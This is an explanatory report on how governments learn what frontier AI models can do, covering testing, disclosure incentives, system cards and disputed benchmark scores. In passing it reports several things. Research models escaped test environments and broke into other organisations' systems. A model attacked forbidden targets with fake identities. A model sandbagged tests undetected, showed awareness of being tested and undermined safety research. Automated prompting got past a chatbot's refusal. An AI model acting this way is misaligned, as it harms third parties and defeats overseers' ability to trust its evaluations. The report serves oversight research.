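# How governments come to know what frontier AI systems can do

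## What governments need to know and who knows it first

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents built on them. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train these models and usually find out what a new one can do before any government does. Officials want to know early so that they can prepare a response. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, points out that companies and governments could restrict access to a dangerous new skill, use it for defense or tighten export controls, but that all of these take time to arrange.

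However, developers do not know a model's abilities just from having built it. Training usually starts with a simple task, predicting the next fragment of text across a large and varied body of data, and broad abilities emerge that no engineer specified. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly this way. So developers also have to look for them, but they can start first and have full access to the model.

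### Capability, behaviour and tests

A capability is what a system can do when someone uses it well, which may be much more than it does for an ordinary user. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in spring 2026 four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The chatbot was capable of producing the recipe even though it typically refused. Anthropic offers its general customers Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gives a few trusted partners the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. An official who tried only Fable 5 would learn mostly about its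 safeguards and little about how well the model can hack.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a set of questions with an expert's marking scheme, or a task such as "capture the flag", in which an AI agent has to find text that the testers have hidden in a target computer system. The score depends on both the model and the testers' efforts to get its best performance, known as elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the main methods: better-worded instructions, different settings, extra training on the subject, ways around the safeguards, and "scaffolding", meaning software that gives the model tools and lets it try repeatedly. The institute added that it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user might.

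This is why a test can show that a capability exists but cannot easily show that it is absent. If the agent finds the flag, it can find flags of that kind. However, testers who tune their methods on the same tasks they later score will overestimate the model, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. If the agent fails, the model may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or stopped too soon. AISI also raises the possibility that someone might manipulate a future system into failing particular tests. To conclude that the skill is absent, a tester has to argue that nobody else would have got more out of the model, which depends on other people's ingenuity as well as on the model. If the tester wrongly concludes that the skill is absent, that is a false negative.

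In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, the company said that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. If a developer with full access to its model could not rule out a dangerous capability, a government institute with a few days of limited access is unlikely to be able to.

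### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, shows how a developer can learn what a model can do before governments do, and how governments can partly catch up. Anthropic let its staff use an early version from 24 February, after reviewing the model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its makers intend). On 7 April it announced the model and published a *System Card* (2026) describing its tests and the risks it found. It did not release the model to the public because of the risk to other people's software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quoted the head of the company's testing team saying that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", and unlike earlier models it could also write the code to exploit them. AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access,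 released its findings six days after the announcement.

| Stage | What the developer knows | What a government can know |
|---|---|---|
| Training (Mythos Preview: before 24 February) | Computing power, data and design; results of any tests on unfinished versions | What the developer tells it |
| Internal deployment (from 24 February) | How the model performs in its own staff's daily work; results of its evaluations | What the developer tells it, including any risk summaries the law requires |
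| Announcement and limited release (from 7 April) | The same, plus reports from partners | The system card, and its own test results if it has access |
| General release (later, with Fable 5) | The same, plus records of how customers use the model | Its own tests of the public version, and the findings of users, researchers and rival firms |

The six weeks between 24 February and 7 April matter most here. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's own statements that staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development and that its users reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. These reports are rich evidence about capability that nobody outside the company could collect. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that customers, journalists and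 competitors reveal information about a product on sale whether or not its maker wants them to, which doesn't happen with a model in internal use. They add that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or start training runs. The system used inside the company can therefore be more capable in practice than the one on sale, even when both rest on the same model.

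Developers and outsiders often base their judgments of AI capabilities on different models. In August 2026 Anthropic described "Model 2", which it used heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data but had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the improvement was smaller than the jump to Mythos earlier that year. By November the gap between released and unreleased models was larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen anonymous sources in reporting that both companies held models far stronger than anything they had released. Part of the sources' account can be checked. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* points out that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer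 science, with proofs that anyone can download and check by machine in minutes. There is nothing comparable to download for hacking or AI research, so outsiders must rely on insiders' accounts of how far ahead the unreleased models are in those fields.

### Four questions that need different evidence

"What can AI do?" is really several questions, and an answer to one may be no help with the others.

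An official may want to know what a particular model can do now. Skilled testers with time and access to the model can find out much of this.

Governments may also need to know how fast capabilities are growing, which takes a series of comparable measurements and some idea of what drives the trend. Evidence on the drivers is shaky. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A government planning on the low figure would expect much slower progress over the next decade than one planning on the high figure.

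Even a cautious government also needs to know what rivals abroad have, because, as Barnett notes, a state that slows its own developers risks falling behind others. Some of this is easy to find out. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the US government's testing centre could assess it without asking permission. The centre can't assess a model this way if a foreign company keeps it to itself.

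Finally, officials may ask which AI systems developers use internally, and for what. Testing a model does not answer this. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a government could instead request the share of a company's computing power that goes to running internal models, how long those models work without human direction, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Only the company has records of these.

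### The case for a government's own view

The proposal that governments should examine AI for themselves predates the current institutions. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously, much as they measure inflation, instead of convening experts whenever something alarming happened. Whittlestone and Clark, who worked at Anthropic at the time, predicted that without this monitoring the information gap between companies and the state would widen, new products would surprise policymakers, and hurried lawmaking would follow. Under their plan, governments would test what was on the market and would not seek more inside information than an ordinary customer could expect.

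Two years later, that no longer seemed enough. OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's design or the computing power used to train it, and Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, described a "foresight gap" in which the British government could not see new capabilities coming. They pointed to the panicky policymaking after ChatGPT's launch. The 2021 paper had predicted more or less this, but Whittlestone was an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent verdict. They wanted developers to report evaluation results and computing power to the government before, during and after training, if possible giving at least a month's notice before training began and again before release. Three leading developers had just promised the UK early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone thought this useful but no replacement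 for reports, which could arrive before a model was finished and would include evaluations that officials lacked the skill to run and facts that nobody can learn by using the model.

Anderljung and colleagues went further in the same year and called for registration and reporting requirements, because they thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. Jade Leung, a lead author who was then at OpenAI, is now AISI's chief technology officer.

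### Three institutions and six routes

The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has about 100 staff and £360 million in public funding. It has no regulatory power and tests models with the developers' cooperation. According to The New York Times, it receives no information about how the leading models are trained.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, belongs to the standards agency NIST in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 its official name had become the NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*|

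The US center for AI safety makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests American and foreign models, and was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although NIST was still inviting comments on its draft guidance.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act's obligations for these models took effect in August 2025, so the office can rely on law where the other two rely on agreement. Kwon and Casper find those obligations strongest when a developer puts a model on the market, which requires a detailed report. For internal systems, the main document is a high-level safety framework.

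These bodies, and the governments around them, have six routes to knowledge about capabilities:

- developers' own reports, whether voluntary or required by law
- surveys, interviews and forecasts, which gather what informed people believe
- joint bodies in which government and industry share information
- people who move between the two sides, such as seconded staff, and assessors who work inside a developer
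- government institutes that test models themselves
- computing power, which a state can use for its own experiments and can also count, since the amount that goes into training is a clue to what comes out

### How to judge a route

Which models does it cover? A route that begins at public release would have missed Model 2 altogether, however careful the work.

Reading a summary, querying a model and inspecting a company's internal records give very different depths of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would hold up even against deception.

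Mulani and Whittlestone hoped for a month's notice before release. In July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting days, down from weeks in the past, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Developers can shape the evidence about what an AI system can do by choosing which version testers see or which results go into a summary. Governments can shape it too. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

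The hardest question to answer is how often a source has been right, because the truth about a capability may emerge late or not at all. A mathematical proof is easy to check, but more often the check comes after release, when thousands of users try things that the testers did not. Even then, a surprise does not always mean the earlier test was wrong. If somebody writes better scaffolding six months later, the same model will do more, and the original result may still have been a fair account of what anyone could get from it at the time. So a claim about capability needs a date and a description of the tools and effort behind it before anyone can judge its accuracy.

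Outsiders may never test a model that stays inside the company. If they don't, and the developer wrongly reports that the model lacks some dangerous skill, nobody will refute the report and the error will be missing from any count of known errors. The number of known false negatives is therefore a minimum. When the truth can't be established, the best substitute is agreement between independent sources, and two reports that both draw on the developer's own tests should count as one source.

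In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, Holz argued that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for disclosing this, but argued that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. The claim about discovery is slightly too strong. According to Tech Policy Press, Hugging Face, one of the victims, detected and contained the intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. During those five days, Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in and OpenAI had the model responsible, but neither had connected the two.

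## When developers gain by telling less than they know

A break-in can go unexplained for five days without anybody hiding anything. But a developer may also know what its model can do and prefer not to tell the government. Economists have studied such situations since the early 1980s, and their best-known result, a hopeful one, is that under the right conditions a party gains nothing by keeping quiet.

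### Why silence can give a developer away

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom modelled a salesman who can show buyers information about a product or withhold it. In equilibrium, the buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year in a paper on warranties. Economists call this result "unravelling".

Suppose each developer has a model whose risk is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. The developer knows its number and can either prove it to the government for free or say nothing. Every developer wants to look as safe as possible. If nobody discloses, the government's best guess about a silent developer is the average, 50, so every developer below 50 can look safer by disclosing. Once they have all disclosed, the silent developers lie between 50 and 100. The government's guess rises to 75, which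 gives developers between 50 and 75 a reason to disclose too. The guess then rises to 87.5 and 93.75, halving the distance to 100 each time, until only a developer at 100 has nothing to gain by disclosing and the government has learned every developer's number without compelling anyone to reveal it.

This works only if the government treats silence as bad news. Consumers may not, and a VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". The argument also requires that the government can check the developer's claims, that disclosure burdens the developer little, and that the government knows the developer has the information, all three of which are doubtful for frontier AI.

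A developer can prove that its model has a capability by demonstrating it, as OpenAI did with its mathematical proofs. But unravelling starts with the safest developers, who would have to prove that their models lack a dangerous capability, which a test can't easily establish. If the developer at 30 can't prove that it is at 30, unravelling never begins. Published reports such as system cards don't solve the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Unravelling should work better when the audience is investors, because the developers with most to gain from speaking to them have strong models and can demonstrate them.

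Disclosure can also harm a developer. Suppose that proving its number hurts a developer as much as looking 10 points riskier. Then everyone below 80 still discloses, but those above 80 stay silent and the government reads their silence as 90. Disclosing would leave a developer at 85 as badly off as if the government rated it 95, which is worse than the 90 it gets by staying silent. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), such harms prevent full disclosure only when they outweigh the benefit for some of those deciding whether to disclose. In this example, the riskiest developers stay silent, and they are the ones the government most wants to hear from. In practice, disclosure can expose trade secrets, create legal liability and help criminals. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted legal protection for companies that disclose risks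 early. They also suggested giving the details only to trusted technical bodies, which would reduce the harm from disclosure but not eliminate it.

A government may also be unsure whether the developer knows the answer. If one developer in five has never measured its model's risk, and the government can't tell which ones, the process stops at about 69. Developers that know their number is higher can stay silent and be mistaken for those that never measured it. If half of all developers have never measured it, the process stops at about 59. This doubt is reasonable in AI, where even OpenAI could not at first rule out that Astra had reached its "critical" level. The doubt also gives developers a reason not to run tests whose results they might regret.

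Knowledge about an AI system also goes out of date. In the main model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), senders observe something that keeps changing. Those with fresh observations pay to certify them, while those with old ones stay silent. A developer that last evaluated its system thoroughly before months of further training would be in a similar position to the senders with old observations.

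### Claims that nobody can check

The result changes completely when the government can't check what developers say. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied "cheap talk": messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver can't verify. If every developer wants to look as safe as possible, they will all claim a risk near 0, and the government will learn nothing from these claims.

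Cheap talk can still carry some information when the two sides' interests partly agree. Suppose the government wants to match its precautions to the risk, on the same scale of 0 to 100, and the developer wants precautions too, but always 10 points fewer. The government can't trust exact numbers, because a developer whose risk is 60 would say 50. But a vaguer message can be honest. In the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the most this developer can credibly convey is whether its risk is above or below 70. The government responds to "below" with precautions of 35 and to "above" with 85. A developer at exactly 70 would like 60, which is equally far from both, so no developer above or below 70 gains by lying. If the developer wants 25 points fewer, its messages carry no information.

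How much an official can learn from a developer's unverifiable statement depends on how much the developer's interests differ from the government's. With AI developers, that difference is unusually hard to judge.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Developers have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do, because investors pay for capability and customers, including governments awarding contracts, want the most capable model. But a developer that reports a dangerous capability may invite regulation, have to delay a release, or provide evidence for a later lawsuit against it.

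Anthropic's share prospectus, public since October 2026, shows both pressures. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the prospectus downplayed the danger considerably. By his account, it mentions existential risk only briefly, while the business plan centers on AI that improves AI, which Anthropic says it needs to avoid losing to its rivals. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the filing contained little about risks to everyone else.

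None of this shows what Anthropic knows about its models. The warning about humanity is weak evidence of candour, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The prospectus's brevity about public dangers also gives little reason to suspect concealment, since the document is about the risks of buying shares.

Anthropic's critics disagree about which way it slants the truth. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argued that the company's leaders understate the danger in public, and cited an interview in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoided a direct question about whether AI could kill everyone. *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026) made nearly the opposite complaint, that by naming a model Mythos, Anthropic was inviting people to accept a grand story without asking for the evaluations.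 By then AISI had tested the model and published its findings, so people didn't have to rely on the story alone. Both critics could be right, since a company can talk up what its model can do while playing down the danger.

A developer's statement about its model is easier to judge if we know who heard it and what the developer gave up by making it. OpenAI put off revenue when it slowed Astra's release, which makes its concern more believable than a line in an advertisement. But the delay is still ambiguous evidence, because holding a model back also suggests to investors that it is powerful. Confidential reports to a government have the reverse problem. Confidentiality makes disclosure less harmful to the developer, but investors never see the reports, so unless the government is also a customer, the developer loses most of its motive to exaggerate while still having a motive to understate.

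### Two industries where researchers could check

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit yearly audits since 1996, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more. The other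 plants carried on as before.

Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates in the air, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75–100% of it, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

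Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met its standard, though some still did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparing each firm with itself gave the same result, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

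The banks' case is closer to a developer evaluating its own model. From 2007, new rules let German banks use their own estimates of each borrower's likelihood of default to calculate how much capital they had to hold against losses. A lower estimate meant a lower requirement. Of the 1,603 banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), only 45 took this option. Supervisors approved the banks' models in stages, so for several years a firm might have one loan from a bank whose estimate determined that bank's capital requirement and another from a bank whose estimate did not yet affect its requirement.

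Behn and colleagues found that, for the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29% lower on loans where the estimates affected capital requirements. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks with the most to gain from understating the risk, such as those short of capital, understated it most. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

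The banks did this without any obvious falsification. Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud, and they found no significant change in a bank's estimate for an existing borrower when the new rules began to apply. But the errors were larger for loans issued in the year after the reform than in the year before. Supervisors had examined and approved every model, and banks had to revalidate the models every year. Three other studies found similar patterns in different settings.

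### Where the comparison with AI fails

No test of AI capability is as conclusive as measuring a smokestack again with the same kind of instrument at the same point, or seeing whether a loan defaults within the year. If a government institute finds a hacking skill that a developer reported as absent, the developer may have hidden the skill, or may have tested honestly with weaker tools.

The researchers in Gujarat and Germany also had hundreds of plants and thousands of loans. A single reading just below the limit doesn't show that an auditor lied, so they needed many readings to detect false reporting. A few developers releasing a few major models a year won't produce enough cases for a government to detect moderate understatement this way, or to test which reforms reduce it. Plants and banks gained by reporting less pollution and less risk to their regulators, but developers also sell the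 systems they report on, so we can't infer from these studies whether developers' errors lean toward understatement or overstatement overall.

The banks' experience probably applies best to AI developers, because it didn't depend on anyone falsifying a number. A developer must decide which version of a model to test, how long to spend on elicitation and when to accept a low score as final. If a high score would delay a release, its staff may stop testing once they have a reassuring result, and they may sincerely believe what they report.

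The lesson from Gujarat about who chooses and pays the checker applies most directly to private auditors and embedded assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they disclose financial ties, and that standard contracts prevent developers from shopping around for lenient auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. AISI is publicly funded, so it doesn't rely on fees from developers, but it still needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. A developer that disliked one report could offer less access for the next.

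## What developers choose to publish about their models

The public learns about a developer's testing mainly from the system card, the document the developer publishes with a new model. A card usually describes the training in general terms, gives scores on tests of skill and safety, summarises outside testers' findings and lists the safeguards. The public sees little of how the developer decides which version of a model to test and when to stop testing. Laws now require some reporting of this kind, but developers published system cards before any law required it, and they still choose most of the tests and write the text themselves.

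### One card and who could check it

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model, which it had delayed in August. It reports that Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more likely to respect restrictions. It also admits that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Some of the evidence comes from public tests that anyone can repeat, and some from records that only OpenAI's staff can see.

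| What OpenAI reports | Basis | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of help for clinicians | A public test, with OpenAI's formula for penalising long answers | Yes, with ordinary paid access |
| Astra has reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity | OpenAI's judgment under its own policy | Partly: a skilled tester could look for the skills, but would need a version without the safeguards |
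| Attacks using hidden instructions succeed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for Sol | 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, an outside security firm | Gray Swan can; others would need its attacks |
| Astra attacked forbidden targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises | Tests by the UK's AISI | AISI can; others would need its simulation |
| Astra drew 34 serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, against 73 for Sol | Past work by OpenAI's staff, judged by OpenAI's own monitoring system | Only from inside the company |
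| Staff use Astra under encryption, access controls and constant monitoring | OpenAI's description | Only from inside the company |
| OpenAI trained Astra on "diverse datasets" | OpenAI's description | No: the claim is too vague to check |

OpenAI misconfigured the HealthBench test and published incorrect scores for Astra. It corrected them 19 days later, on 22 September, and recorded the correction in a dated change log. This was the easiest result to check. The claims that matter most to a government, about hacking and about use inside the company, are much harder for an outsider to check.

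The outside results in the card also change how one reads OpenAI's own results. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted a decoy, a way to cheat by attacking a system outside the exercise. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoy 55.4% of the time at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. AISI simulated a different situation, in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in this simulation, for example by inventing fake identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. AISI couldn't tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting it was in a simulation. OpenAI warned that a zero on its own test didn't show that Astra would respect every boundary, and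 readers are much more likely to take that warning seriously when they see AISI's result a few pages later.

OpenAI also published findings that a company seeking only to reassure readers would have left out. Apollo Research, another outside tester, had three days with the model. At the highest effort setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests, when told to, without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had seen Astra do this only when instructed, but the finding makes any low score in a future card harder to trust.

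Simula, a Norwegian research centre, compared Anthropic's June 2026 system card with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because those results depended on internal testing software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't use. Simula found similar practices across the industry.

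### The promises and who kept them

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. Developers made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve of those developers later published "safety frameworks", policies that describe how they will identify dangerous capabilities and respond to them.

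Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 companies had reported their models' capabilities, which helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The others may also have shared information, since a company that briefed officials in private and published nothing about it would not have earned the point.

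*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and a middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies. But companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

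Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has already seen the answers may get a high score without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

The safety frameworks did worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall. In many frameworks, the company says only that it "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, so an outsider can't tell whether it has kept its word. Some companies had also weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining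 why.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies in July 2026, using public data and information the companies supplied. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

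These studies measure how complete the companies' disclosures are, or how good their policies look on paper, but not whether the published figures are right. The Future of Life Institute put OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader range of evaluations and worked with a variety of outside testers. That is a good reason to expect better evidence, but it doesn't show that the results were accurate. Wang and colleagues gave Meta, like every other signatory, its point for reporting capabilities. A few months later, Meta published scores for Llama 4 that came from a different version of the model than the one it released. Finding errors like that requires someone to measure the model again.

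### When outsiders measured again

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. The test is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to what the model can carry forward. The standard software keeps only the notes the model writes down, while the adapter also preserves its private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of losing the early parts. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none".

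OpenAI's figure was accurate for one set of conditions, but press reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard software. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. The 99.9% is useful to an official who wants to know what Astra can do when someone uses it well, but measuring how fast models are improving requires two scores from the same set-up.

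Five weeks earlier, the outside measurement had been less informative than OpenAI's own. Sol scored 13.3% on the public version of the games with ARC Prize's software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensing turned on, both of which the company uses in its own products. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer were fair, but software written specially for the test was not. The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, interpreted his reply as a concession that ARC Prize's score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

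The independent testers had underestimated what the model could do, and the developer corrected them because the low score made its product look bad. If outsiders got a low score when testing whether the model could help with biological weapons, the developer would have much less reason to explain how to get a higher one.

Similar disputes go back to 2025. OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the test and had apparently told its maker, Epoch AI, not to disclose this until the day of the announcement. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 that April, it scored about 10%. OpenAI may have used better scaffolding, more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the model it released was not the one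 it had demonstrated. In the Llama 4 dispute, Meta also admitted that month to promoting scores from a different model from the one it gave developers, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later conceded that the company had "fudged" the results.

### Other ways to shape a report

A developer can also rerun its tests and choose among the results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the Astra launch post and finds that several numbers changed within hours. Astra's rate of made-up answers fell from 4.2% to 2% and later went back up. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Sol's score on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because OpenAI had switched to an effort setting that it doesn't sell. Some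 of the changes favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few percentage points and that it was fixing the figures to give its best estimate.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought late changes were normal, since the model and the test software are often still changing in the last days before a launch. Both explanations could be right. OpenAI says that it reports the best score at any effort setting. The draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at the highest effort, while the final figure matches the best result from ARC Prize's six settings. Picking the best of six tends to overstate the typical result a little even if every run is honest, though here the difference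 was only about one point. For a dangerous skill, the highest score is the right one to report, but a developer that wanted to look safe could publish a typical score instead.

The choice of tests can matter more than the choice of runs. OpenAI's announcement featured three tests on which Astra scored 98% or more. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. It also put Astra's "hallucination" rate at 51%, down from 92% for Sol, while OpenAI's figure was about 4%. The two rates measure different things, since Artificial Analysis counts how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. But Reuel and Hardy complained that the system card has "barely any details" about OpenAI's test, not even the number of questions, so readers can't tell how the two rates relate.

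Releasing a card with the model also helps the developer, because outsiders can't dispute the card before release and most of the press coverage appears before any corrections. A change log at least lets readers see the edits. Anthropic published a log two days after its June card. The corrections included the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test and several charts that named the wrong version of the model. OpenAI kept a log for its system card, but Forlini had to use an internet archive to find the changes to the launch post.

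A developer can also disclose a bad result where few people will notice it. AISI found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding in the June card, but Simula's reviewers objected that it was reported quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They also reported that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material in its training data, although it still disclosed more than its competitors did.

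Finally, a company can make its claims harder to check by restricting the model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, some of the independent testers' questions never reached Fable 5 because Anthropic's filters led the service to refuse them or pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers also held back their private questions because Anthropic insisted on keeping all prompts for 30 days. There are good safety reasons for such filters, but the resulting scores partly measure Opus 4.8, and a government that relied on them could underestimate Fable 5.

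### What developers revealed about their own accidents

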